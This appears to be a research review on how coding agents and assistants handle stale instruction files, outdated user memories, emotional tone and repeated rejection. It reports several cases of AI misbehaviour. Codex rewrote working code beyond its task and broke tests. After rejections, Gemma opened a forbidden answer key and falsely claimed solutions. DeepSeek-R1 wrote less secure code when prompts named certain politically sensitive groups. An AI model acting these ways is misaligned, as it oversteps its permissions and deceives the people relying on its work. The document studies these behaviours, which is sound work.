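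Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of instruction files had never changed after their first commit, though an unedited file isn't necessarily wrong. They also found stale lines in busy, well-maintained projects. For 13 days after the database company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, one of its files still contained instructions for agents to assume version 18 and skip the newer patterns. In OpenAI's Codex repository, an AGENTS.md file included, for 24 days, an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

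### Whether instruction files help at all

Outdated lines would matter little if agents ignored instruction files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four pairings of agent and model on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known ones whose developers had written instruction files. Compared with having no file, files the agents generated lowered success by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while the developers' own files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The generated files raised the cost of a run by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second, and the average costs for the developers' files work out about 19% higher than with no file.

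The agents clearly read the files. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. That comparison is partly between different projects, but on the same tasks, adding a file also led agents to run more tests and use more of the project's own tools. The files' overviews of the code were less useful. Agents with a file took about as many steps to reach the first relevant source file as agents without one, and GPT-5.1 Mini took more, partly because it searched for instruction files that were already in its context.

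The instructions in a file changed behaviour, but the descriptions of the project mostly didn't help. An agent can list the folders in one step, so an overview adds little that it couldn't easily find itself. The result therefore doesn't show that models can't use an instruction file as information.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found one description that did seem to help. The instruction file of opshin, a compiler project, contains a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per run without any project notes, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.67 times when it could look up the same text itself. This is at best a hint, because it comes from four tasks and an analysis that Khatri added afterwards. The result is plausible, though, because an agent without the warning can discover that the suite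 is slow only by waiting for it.

Khatri also found no measurable effect on success over 288 runs. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its attempts without a file and 55.6% with one, and Codex solved 58.8% and 56.9%. With only 15 tasks for one agent and 17 for the other, the study had about a 43% chance of missing even a true difference of 30 points. Khatri's analysis of the near misses is more persuasive than the statistics. In one task, the agent needed to refresh a login token before it expired but instead wrote code that tried again after a failure, and an ordinary instruction file would not have told it to refresh the token early.

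### Conventions that the code no longer follows

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might call for print() while the code used a logging library. They tested 16 kinds of convention, each in both directions, so that a model's own preferences couldn't favour the file or the code. Each agent was asked to add a feature. The request described only what the feature should do, but writing it required four or five choices between the two conventions. Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent did every project twice in each of two conditions, for 320 runs in total.

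In one condition, the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project, contained an extra sentence instructing the agent to follow the existing code whenever the documentation and the code disagree, and to list the inconsistencies in its final reply.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the file, without the sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices that followed the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
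| Choices that followed the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, without the sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Across both agents, 90.1% of choices followed the stale file when the sentence was absent. Claude Code usually pointed out the problem but followed the file anyway. One of its replies listed four modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code needed correcting. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote working modules to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. In one case, Codex had replaced a named list of column types with plain strings, and the tests could no longer find the list.

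The code is far better evidence of how the project works now than the file is, because several modules that run and pass their tests use one convention, while a single line of prose mentions the other. A model weighing evidence about current practice would follow the code, at least once it had noticed the disagreement, and Claude Code noticed nearly every time. Xu and Wu explain its choice to follow the file by the instruction hierarchy, since the file reaches the model as an instruction and the code only as tool output.

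The extra sentence supports this explanation. It raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4% and stopped the rewriting entirely, although it contains no facts about the projects. It also didn't have the advantage of coming last, because both harnesses put the user's file before the project's file in the same message. It changes which source has priority. The evidence is slightly weaker for Codex, because the sentence also included an instruction to look for inconsistencies, which Codex may not have detected before. Claude Code had already detected them, so the priority rule must account for most of the effect there.

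#### A reason to follow the file

The agents may have had a better reason than obedience, though. A team that decides to abandon its logging library might change the instruction file in a morning and the code over the next six months. In the meantime, the project would look like one of Xu and Wu's, with a file that specifies print() and modules that all use logging. On this reading, the code is the best evidence of what the team has done, but the file is the best evidence of what the team wants next, so the extra sentence would count as information about the user's wishes. This doesn't excuse the broken tests, but it makes the agents' behavior in the 90.1% of cases seem more reasonable.

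Xu and Wu kept the file's wording and its place in the context the same, so their results fit both readings. Two further conditions would help separate them. One would move the line into a document that the agent opens itself, which should weaken the line's effect if the model treats it as a command. The other would leave the line in place and add the project's history, with dates showing that the code changed after someone wrote the line. Those dates should strongly affect a model that is inferring what the team wants but have very little effect on one that is following orders.

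The same ambiguity limits the fix. In all 40 projects, the file was outdated rather than the code. In a project halfway through a planned change, the sentence would presumably make agents keep writing code in the old style.

#### Code as weak evidence

A few months earlier, in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written engineering standard and working code that contradicted it in 39 trials. The agents followed the standard on every contested decision. They might have done so only because the standard described sensible practice, so the researchers wrote a standard that demanded worse practice than the existing code. The agents still followed it. For example, they divided money as floating-point numbers, which can't represent most decimal amounts exactly, even though the existing code counted whole cents.

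Another experiment compared three conditions with ten trials each and scored 3,385 decisions. The agents chose the better form 100% of the time with a correct standard, 33% with no standard, and 0% with a standard that required the worse form.

When the code demonstrated the better form and nothing contradicted it, the agents still followed its example only 33% of the time. The code had little influence even then, so the standard had little to override in the other results. Xu and Wu's agents, with different models and tasks, matched the code in 91.4% of choices when instructed to. It seems that agents can infer a convention from code but mostly don't follow it unless an instruction tells them to. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the standard prevailed because of its authority, its prose form, or the order in which the agents read things.

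An agent probably doesn't stop following outdated rules as a session goes on, either. Mohammadi and colleagues stated sixteen rules once and then gave an agent up to 96 unrelated tasks, one after another. In all seven trials, the agent was still following every rule at the end, after about 140,000 tokens, without rereading them. Those rules were correct, but a model has no obvious way to forget only the outdated ones.

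Models don't always follow outdated instructions. In Xu and Wu's study, Claude Code followed the file less than half the time on two of the 16 kinds of convention, those for money and for configuration. It isn't clear why these two were different.

### Commands and paths that no longer work

A convention can be out of date and still produce working code. A path can't. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, searched active open-source projects for instruction files that name a path the developers had since moved, and chose three real cases:

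- In pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, the file gave a command that runs the tests in tests/ifds, but the tests had moved to tests/analysis/ifds.
- In aghub, a Rust project, the file listed steps for adding a component and put the new code in a folder that had moved.
- In cog, which packages machine-learning models, the file gave the old location of one source file.

For each project, they made up bugs that the project's own tests would catch, 22 in all, and asked Claude Code to fix them with the stale line left in, corrected or removed. Everything else stayed the same. With two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and five to seven repeats, this gave 732 runs. The table shows how many of them used the old path:

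| Outdated line | Left in | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a source file (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

All three lines were in the context from the start of every session, so their presence alone doesn't explain whether agents used them. That depended on whether the agent needed what the line described to do the task. Every bug fix ends with running the tests, so nearly every pyflow run used the test command. None of the cog tasks needed the file in question, and agents used the bug report, a folder listing or a test run to find the faulty file within two calls.

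The aghub results show the same thing within a single case. When the bug report was vague, 39 of 40 runs went to the old folder. When it named the broken function, Haiku went there in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20. Sonnet's result is a little odd, because the report also gave the function's current module. Even with the line removed, 20 of 80 runs tried the old folder, because its name was a natural guess from the code's layout.

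This also explains most of the contrast with Xu and Wu. They designed their feature requests so that every run had to choose between conventions, and so every run depended on the stale lines. Their 90.1% is the rate at which agents follow a stale line once the work depends on it, and the pyflow figure of 78 in 80 is much the same. In an ordinary project, a given task never touches many of the lines, so stale lines will do less damage on average than they did in Xu and Wu's experiment.

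#### What the detour costs

Using the old path hardly affected whether agents fixed the bug. In pyflow, they succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with each version of the line. But agents almost always fixed these small bugs, so a stale line had little chance of lowering the success rate. It might do more harm on harder tasks.

The extra work was clearest in Sonnet's pyflow runs, which took 7.8 tool calls with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. The difference isn't statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons, and Mehtiyev and colleagues detected no extra effort for Haiku or for the other two projects as a whole. Sonnet also took 7.8 calls with the line deleted, because it had to work out how to run the tests.

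A less visible problem is that the stale command often seemed to succeed. The old folder was gone, so the test program found no tests and exited with an error. But the agents had sent its output through a second command that keeps only the first or last few lines, and the shell reported that command's success instead of the test program's error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 stale runs, the first check after the fix ran no tests. This never happened with the corrected line. The output still showed that no tests had run, and Sonnet generally tried again.

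Agents recovered in 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, typically within two more calls. They dropped the line from the instruction file once they found that it didn't match the project, as a sensible reader would drop a wrong fact. This isn't strong evidence against the command account, though, because even an agent obeying an order can't keep testing a folder that doesn't exist. An outdated convention, such as calling print(), doesn't cause this kind of failure, so it can survive any number of successful runs.

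The billing project is a worse case than pyflow because the tests left in its old folder still pass, so an agent that follows the outdated instruction gets no error message.

#### Nobody corrects the file

None of the 732 runs edited an instruction file, and no final reply suggested correcting the outdated line. Only 21 of the 133 runs that used an old path mentioned the mismatch to the user. The task was to fix a bug, so leaving the documentation alone is defensible, but the next session will start with the same wrong line.

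Sonnet's silence is surprising because the same model in the same harness mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs in Xu and Wu's experiments. Perhaps Sonnet mentions a conflict when it remains visible in the finished work, as a new print() among logging calls does, but not when it has already worked around it. The pyflow runs loosely fit this explanation. When the report named the function, Sonnet usually ran into the problem while checking its fix, and it mentioned the missing folder in 17 of 20 runs. When the report was vague, Sonnet ran into the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and mentioned it in none of the 20 runs.

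### Facts about a user that have changed

Many assistants also keep notes about the user from earlier conversations. These memories go out of date as instruction files do, but most are statements rather than instructions, so the instruction hierarchy gives less reason to expect a model to favor an outdated memory over newer information.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests changes in a user's circumstances that the user never announces. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it should affect any advice about commuting. The researchers wrote 400 such pairs of messages and placed each pair in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of the pairs, both messages concern the same fact, such as where the user lives. In the other half, a change in one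 fact affects another, as the broken leg affects cycling to work.

Each pair came with three questions. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds. Another takes the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan since the user rides every day. The third asks for help that depends on the new situation, such as a commuting plan for the week, and mentions neither fact. The table gives the percentage of good answers, first for changes to the same fact and then for knock-on changes:

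| System | Recognises the change | Rejects the old premise | Applies the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
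| CUPMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

GPT-5.4 may have failed to find the newer message in such a long history. That can't be the main problem for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which recognised 92% of the same-fact changes when asked but still accepted the old premise in 70% of the matching questions. Claude Code behaved similarly with stale files, where noticing the conflict also did little to change the outcome.

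The premise questions are somewhat unfair. A message saying that the user rides every day is the newest evidence in the context, and the user's leg might have healed. A model that relies on the user's latest statement is reasoning quite well. The ideal answer would mention the leg and ask about it, but a score near zero on these questions doesn't show that a model can't update. Some of the knock-on cases are debatable too. In one, the model is supposed to infer that the user has left Portland because they found a desert scorpion in their boot, but they might have been on holiday.

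The gap remains with the third kind of question, which avoids the problem with premises. Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76% of same-fact changes but applied only 39% of them when planning. So a model can state the right fact when asked, yet fail to use it in an answer that depends on it.

#### Finding the new fact and still using the old one

LightMem is a memory system that stores facts from past conversations and retrieves those that seem relevant to a question. For the premise questions, it retrieved the newer evidence 77.5% of the time, but the answer was still wrong in 99.0% of those cases. The old memory usually came first, which isn't surprising, since a question about cycling resembles a memory about cycling more than one about a broken leg. LightMem could also have updated the old memory earlier, when it stored the new fact. It found the matching old memory in 60.5% of cases, but classified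 only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update.

Chao and colleagues built CUPMem to make that decision more carefully. When a new conversation arrives, CUPMem looks for older memories that the new facts might affect, even indirectly, and marks them as current, outdated or uncertain. The model that answers questions sees these marks. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly by making it better at recognising changes and rejecting old premises. It helped less with applying changes, where GPT-4o-mini scored 32.0% and 43.0%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system. The same team designed both CUPMem and the test, so it could score lower on other tests.

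Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, also marked memories as doubtful when they depended on an outdated one, such as restaurant suggestions for a city the user has left. Switching off that step raised wrong answers from 3 to 11 out of 300, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their test supplied the links between memories in advance.

### Two versions of the same fact

When a system stores both the old and new versions of a fact, the model may see them side by side. Liu's secret codes, in the previous section, created a similar conflict but gave no clue to which code was current. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests what happens when there is such a clue. It uses 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as the cyclist Peter Sagan's team. Each version is stored as a short statement, and the system is asked for the current one. Murshed reports results for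 the 468 facts not used to tune the systems.

A search by similarity has no reason to prefer the newer statement, because both name Sagan and a team. It ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions. Murshed then gave the top five statements to one of two models, Qwen2.5-14B or GLM-4.6, and scored the answers, with and without the year attached to each statement:

| How the system picks statements | Current version ranked first | Qwen, no years | GLM, no years | Qwen, with years | GLM, with years |
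|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| By similarity, then the newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| By name, newest first, all versions kept | 98.9% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| By name, newest first, old versions deleted | 98.9% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

The last two rows are the most informative because both systems put the same statement first for every question and differ only in what follows it. When old versions appeared further down the list without years, Qwen's accuracy was 65.6 points lower and GLM's was 29.5 points lower. Adding the years removed nearly all of the difference. This suggests that both models, though not among the strongest, could use dates well but had no way to choose between two undated statements, which nobody else could do either.

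Qwen scored only 32.7%, though, which is worse than guessing. A fact in this test has about two versions, so guessing would score a little under 50%. Part of the reason may be that an answer naming both versions counts as wrong. The order of the statements also mattered. Reordering them by date put Qwen 22.9 points below plain similarity search, but when Murshed reversed that order, Qwen scored 13.9 points above it. One possible explanation is that Qwen has learned that later text in a document or conversation is usually newer. It would then reasonably take the last statement as the current one, and a system that lists the newest first would mislead it.

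Some real memory systems store the information needed to filter out outdated facts but don't use it when searching. Graphiti marks a fact as invalid when a newer one contradicts it, and it did so for 157 of 179 replaced facts, but its default search ignores the marks. In a smaller test on 150 facts, the default search ranked the current version first for 34.7% of questions. That rose to 83.3% when Murshed made the search respect the marks. Deleting old versions is also risky, because the system can misjudge which statements are about the same fact. Murshed reimplemented ERASE, a published method that asks a model to edit or delete old entries as new ones arrive. With Qwen2.5-14B making the decisions, the search returned no version of the fact for 13.3% of questions.

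### Old constraints that agents don't check

In the experiments so far, the newer evidence was in the context or in the store that supplies it, but in practice an agent may have to look for it. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six one-line memories from earlier work, each with a link to the record behind it, and let them open two of these records before making a business decision. According to one memory, a targeted discount had lost customers and nobody should use it again. A competitor had just cut its prices, which made the discount tempting. In some runs, a newer record had withdrawn the ban, and an agent that opened the link would see both the old record and its replacement.

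Across six models, agents opened the record behind the ban in 20.1% of runs, below the 33% expected from picking at random. When Nakayashiki replaced the ban and the bad result with neutral text, they opened that record in 66.9% of runs. Agents were less likely to make the check that would have shown the memory to be out of date when the memory sounded settled. When a newer record had withdrawn the ban, they still followed the old memory in 77.3% of runs. The rate was 74.7% in each of two further experiments, one with new wording and one about choosing a supplier.

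Nakayashiki then used one of the two checks to open the right record, regardless of which records the agent had asked for. This raised the share of decisions that matched the current record by 74.0 percentage points in the main run, and by 61 to 89 points in the other versions of the experiment, including one with ten more models. The experimenter knew where the problem was and an agent wouldn't, so this measures how much the missed check affected decisions and isn't a remedy.

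In the main run, all 32 agents that chose to open the new record used the current version, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't. Claude Code did the opposite after reading code that contradicted its instruction file. The most likely reason for the difference is that the archive labelled the old record as superseded, whereas code that differs from a file carries no label. The years in Murshed's test and the extra sentence in Xu and Wu's also indicated which source to prefer. Models did badly when they had to work this out themselves, as in Chao and colleagues' histories.

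Skipping the check may have been reasonable. The agents had only two checks, most written constraints are still in force, and nothing in the memory suggested that this one wasn't. In a repeat of the experiment with four checks, they opened the right record 88.7% of the time. Nakayashiki designed the scenario to make the unchecked constraint the outdated one, so the result doesn't show how often that happens in real work.

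Nakayashiki also tested a one-sentence instruction telling agents to prefer checking memories that state a limit on one of the options. In a version with three such memories, only one of them stale, the instruction raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 16 of 150 to 150 of 150. It worked because the stale memory was among the few that stated a limit, not because it identifies stale memories, so it might miss one that isn't phrased as a limit.

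Dates nearly solved Murshed's problem but did not help with this one. When Nakayashiki added the date of the latest source record to every memory, agents opened the right record no more often than before. Three of the six memories had source records newer than the memory itself, and a date shows only that something has changed, not whether the change matters to the decision.

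## Experiments on the user's tone, cues about the user and repeated rejection

The contractor in the billing example would look for the bug in the same places whether the user's complaint was angry or polite. A model might not, because a message like "STILL sending two. That's twice you've told me it's fixed" combines emotional wording, a report that the last attempt failed, which is evidence about the bug, and a hint about what kind of exchange this is. Perhaps it is one in which a hopeless assistant keeps letting down an exasperated customer, and a model that continues text might respond as that assistant would. Most experiments vary only one or two of these three elements.

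### Emotional wording

In the simplest experiments, the model answers a single question with no earlier attempt, so an angry sentence can't be evidence that an earlier attempt failed. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short expression of happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. One angry expression was "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!"

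Emotional prefixes mostly had little effect on accuracy. On school mathematics, where four models scored about 94 to 95% without a prefix, angry prefixes lowered scores by at most 1.8 percentage points. On medical exam questions, changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made little further difference, and sentences written by people had about the same effect as sentences written by GPT-4o. Results varied most on questions about people's motives and reactions, where the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. An effect is plausible on these questions because a reader might take the emotion as part of the story.

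Paraphrasing the mathematics questions lowered scores more than adding an emotion did. On the paraphrases made for surprise, the four models lost between 6.6 and 7.8 points. But a paraphrase can leave out something needed to answer the question, so these losses may have little to do with emotion.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a small network to pick an emotion for each question. It did at least as well as the average fixed emotion on all five benchmarks they tried, and they conclude that emotional wording carries a weak signal that developers can use. But they didn't compare their network with one that chose among six unemotional sentences, so perhaps any variation in wording would have given the same gain.

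If a user's anger doesn't change a model's accuracy, the model could have noticed the anger and coped with it, or it could have missed it. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) tested these two explanations in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*. They recorded 353 tasks in synthetic speech, each with neutral or frustrated words in a neutral or frustrated voice, and played them to eight models that take in sound directly. They had started with 400 tasks but dropped 47 after checking the rewritten scripts for missing information, which shows how easily rewriting a question to sound frustrated can damage it.

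In a separate request, they asked the models to ignore the words and label the tone of voice. When the words were frustrated and the voice was neutral, the models still labelled 40 to 75% of the clips frustrated, so they had detected the frustration in the words. Yet accuracy stayed about the same for all eight models, with changes ranging from −3.9 to +2.6 points and averaging −0.3. The style of the replies didn't change either.

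The 353 tasks may be too few to detect a loss of 3 or 4 points in a single model, but the average across models makes a general loss of that size unlikely. However, the scripts expressed only mild frustration. They sounded impatient and doubtful that the assistant would take care, but contained no insults or threats, and every task was a single turn.

### Earlier claims about rudeness and politeness

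Earlier studies made stronger claims and contradicted one another. In 2023 Li and colleagues reported that emotional appeals improved models' results. In 2024 Yin and colleagues found that impolite prompts often did worse, though GPT-4 scored slightly higher with the rudest of their eight versions (76.5%) than with the politest (75.8%). In 2025 Dobariya and Kumar reported the reverse in *Mind Your Tone*, with ChatGPT-4o scoring 84.8% on very rude prompts and 80.8% on very polite ones. Their test had 50 questions, so the gap was about two questions.

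It didn't last. In a follow-up with the same main title, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) ran the 50-question test ten times for each tone, and the gap shrank to 0.4 points. They also tried 570 questions, with two more extreme tones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the tones:

| Model | No prefix | Very polite | Very rude | Threatening | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
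| ChatGPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 72.6 | 67.0 | 64.2 | 60.5 |

Rudeness no longer helps ChatGPT-4o, but tone clearly affected GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you" lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points, and heavy flattery lowered Flash Lite's by 10. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone switches a model between modes of reasoning, though they acknowledge that this is speculative.

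Part of the loss may have come from starting the prompt with any odd, irrelevant text, rather than from the emotion in the threat. The neutral prompts had no prefix, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The prompts also required a single-letter answer with no explanation, which kept the models from writing out their working and may have made the weaker ones more sensitive to the added text.

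Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested some of the same polite and rude prefixes on three other models and 1,446 questions. Rudeness significantly lowered accuracy only in some humanities subjects, for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, and the effects mostly lost significance when the subjects were pooled. Together, these results give no reason to expect insults or courtesy to improve a model's answers, but they don't rule out that extreme wording could hurt a small model.

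### Telling a model repeatedly that it is wrong

An angry message usually follows a failure, and the failure may affect the model's reply more than the anger does. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models tasks and then rejected their answers two to seven times, regardless of what the answers were. Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution, so the rejections were correct. Others were ordinary requests or easy questions, such as the capital of France, where a rejection could easily be false. Another model rated the distress expressed in each reply from 0 to 10. One reply that scored 6 included the sentence "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem".

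After seven rejections on the puzzles, Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, reached a distress score of 5 or more in over 70% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for the Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo models. Google's Gemini models also showed raised distress. Plain rejections such as "Still incorrect" were enough to produce high distress scores in Gemma, even without an angry tone.

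Soligo and colleagues then changed one part of the conversation at a time. When the user wrote "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejecting the answer, Gemma's average score on the puzzles stayed at about 1.7, so being stuck alone didn't cause the distress. When the user still rejected the answers but a placeholder replaced Gemma's earlier replies, about 14% of replies scored 5 or more by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when Gemma could see its earlier replies. Much of the escalation therefore came from Gemma's own text, which looks like self-conditioning on distress instead of errors.

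Putting the whole history into one user message made little difference, and 77% of replies still scored 5 or more by the eighth turn. We would expect this if Gemma was continuing a pattern, because a pattern doesn't depend on role labels. But the message still identified the earlier replies as Gemma's, so Gemma could also have been inferring what sort of assistant it was. Attributing the replies to someone else would have been a better test.

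Training also affects how a model responds to such a history. Soligo and colleagues had several models finish partly written replies, using versions from before and after post-training. Before post-training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed distress at broadly similar rates. Post-training raised the rate in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. When the opening was neutral, the post-trained Gemma introduced strong distress in 6% of its continuations, compared with 2% for Gemma before post-training and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

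None of this shows that a model does worse work when its replies express distress. The main puzzles had no solution, so accuracy on them couldn't fall, and Soligo and colleagues didn't compare the correctness of calm and distressed replies on the other tasks. They did see a few refusals, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that it would stop trying.

#### Misbehaviour after rejection

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, studied both the behavior and the tone of Gemma 3 27B after rejection. They cite Soligo and colleagues as evidence of worse task performance, but that study didn't measure it. They first confirmed the change in tone. After four rejections on ordinary requests, Gemma's replies averaged 4.58 on the distress scale, compared with 0.33 in matched conversations without rejection. After seven rejections on impossible puzzles, the figures were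 5.83 and 3.08. The distress fell to almost nothing as soon as the user asked an unrelated question about a refrigerator.

In 72 new scenarios, Gemma then received up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, before it had a chance to misbehave. It could claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, open an answer key it had been told not to read, agree with a false statement, or quit. It misbehaved in 49% of cases after seven neutral replies and 65% after seven rejections. Almost all of the increase came from reading the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common.

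After rejection, Gemma was no worse at correcting arithmetic errors. How frustrated a reply sounded didn't predict misbehaviour, although readings of Gemma's internal states did. Pushing those states towards desperation lowered the misbehaviour rate by 4.0 points, about the same as a push in a random direction. Jhaveri and colleagues call this weak evidence against a causal role, because their pushes were small.

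Distress may therefore not be why Gemma turned to the answer key. Seven rejections are also evidence that honest attempts keep failing, while seven neutral replies leave open the possibility that an earlier answer was correct. Even a calm reader would have more reason to use the key after the rejections. One of Gemma's replies began "I have exhausted all logical approaches", which is a fair summary of the evidence by that point. A useful control would keep the seven neutral replies and then add one flat statement that all seven answers were wrong.

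These studies don't show how the angry message in the billing example affects the third attempt. Luo and colleagues varied the wording without a preceding failure, and the rejection studies mostly either used impossible tasks or didn't score the next answer. To test this, researchers would need to give agents solvable bugs, let them fail, and report the failure politely to some and angrily to others. Gemma would be a poor choice for this test because its reaction to rejection is unusual.

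### Training a calmer model

Soligo and colleagues tried reassuring Gemma in the prompt. They told it that it was naturally calm and didn't take tricky puzzles personally, and they added an encouraging line to each rejection. Its average distress score fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more.

They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one of two replies to the same prompt. Training on only 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated reply to an impossible puzzle, cut the share of replies scoring 5 or more from 35% to 0.3% across all their tests. Distress also fell in replies to ordinary questions, and scores on mathematics, science and reasoning tests didn't drop. Ordinary training on 650 calm replies alone didn't reduce distress.

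Retraining made the model much less likely to start an extremely distressed reply, but it still had trouble recovering once distress was in the context. When Soligo and colleagues gave it such replies, written by another model and cut off shortly before the end, 38% of its continuations scored 5 or more.

Jhaveri and colleagues tried five kinds of training and also measured the side effects. Three used Gemma's own correct solutions to school mathematics problems, rewritten in a calm or neutral voice, and two of those added practice at finding and fixing planted errors. Another trained a joyful character. The last used invented documents that described failed attempts as a normal part of long projects. Every model continued the same conversations, written by the original Gemma, so a calmer history couldn't explain the results. The table gives changes in percentage points:

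| Training | Misbehaviour after seven rejections | Part specific to rejection | Repair of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions and error-fixing | −18.5 | −3.8 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral solutions and error-fixing | −16.3 | +2.0 | about the same |
| Calm solutions only | −11.7 | +2.6 | −3.2 to −2.0 |
| Joyful character | −29.2 | −12.5 | −5.2 |
| Documents about failure | −39.1 | −18.7 | −22.7 |

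The "part specific to rejection" is the change in misbehaviour after rejections minus the change after neutral replies. For the three kinds of training that used solutions, this difference is indistinguishable from zero. Those models misbehaved less in general, but rejection still increased their misbehaviour by about as much as it did before training. The neutral solutions worked nearly as well as the calm ones, so a calm voice wasn't essential.

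Only the joyful character and the documents clearly weakened the effect of rejection, and both made Gemma worse at correcting mistakes. The joyful model caught 24.5% of planted errors, compared with 40.5% for the original. This would be a bad tradeoff for an agent whose last two fixes have failed. A model that has learned to react less strongly to failure may also be less likely to look for its cause, but the experiment doesn't test that.

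Jhaveri and colleagues also filled the context with 32 examples of calm replies to complaints about failure, but Gemma responded with negative emotion. A model that simply copied the replies should have become calmer. Gemma may have responded instead to the 32 complaints in a row, which are strong evidence that the conversation is going badly. The paper gives no figures for this test, so the result is only suggestive.

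### Details about who is asking

A prompt can also reveal something about the user that has no bearing on the task, such as the frustrated tone of voice in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. When the words were neutral, the models labelled that voice frustrated in at most 3.1% of clips, although people judging short excerpts told the two voices apart 65.3% of the time. Seven of the eight models showed no detectable change in accuracy. The eighth, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, scored 7.7 points higher with the frustrated voice, even though it rarely if ever labelled that voice frustrated. No one has explained this gain, which appeared on all four sets of tasks.

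In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, 50 programming tasks and varied one line of the system prompt, which named the organisation the code was for. When no organisation was named, 19% of the programs had security flaws. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe flaws. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code after mentions of the Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a full plan in its reasoning.

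CrowdStrike raises the possibility that training DeepSeek's model on approved political views taught it to associate these words with bad things, and that this association affected the code it writes. This would be a form of emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike doesn't think DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code.

The Tibet example is weaker than it looks because it changes both the place and the type of organisation, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the word "Tibet". CrowdStrike also tested 121 combinations of details with only 250 replies each, and by a rough calculation, chance alone would produce one or two increases that large. The wider pattern is harder to dismiss, because the words that made replies worse were the ones we would suspect given Chinese censorship.

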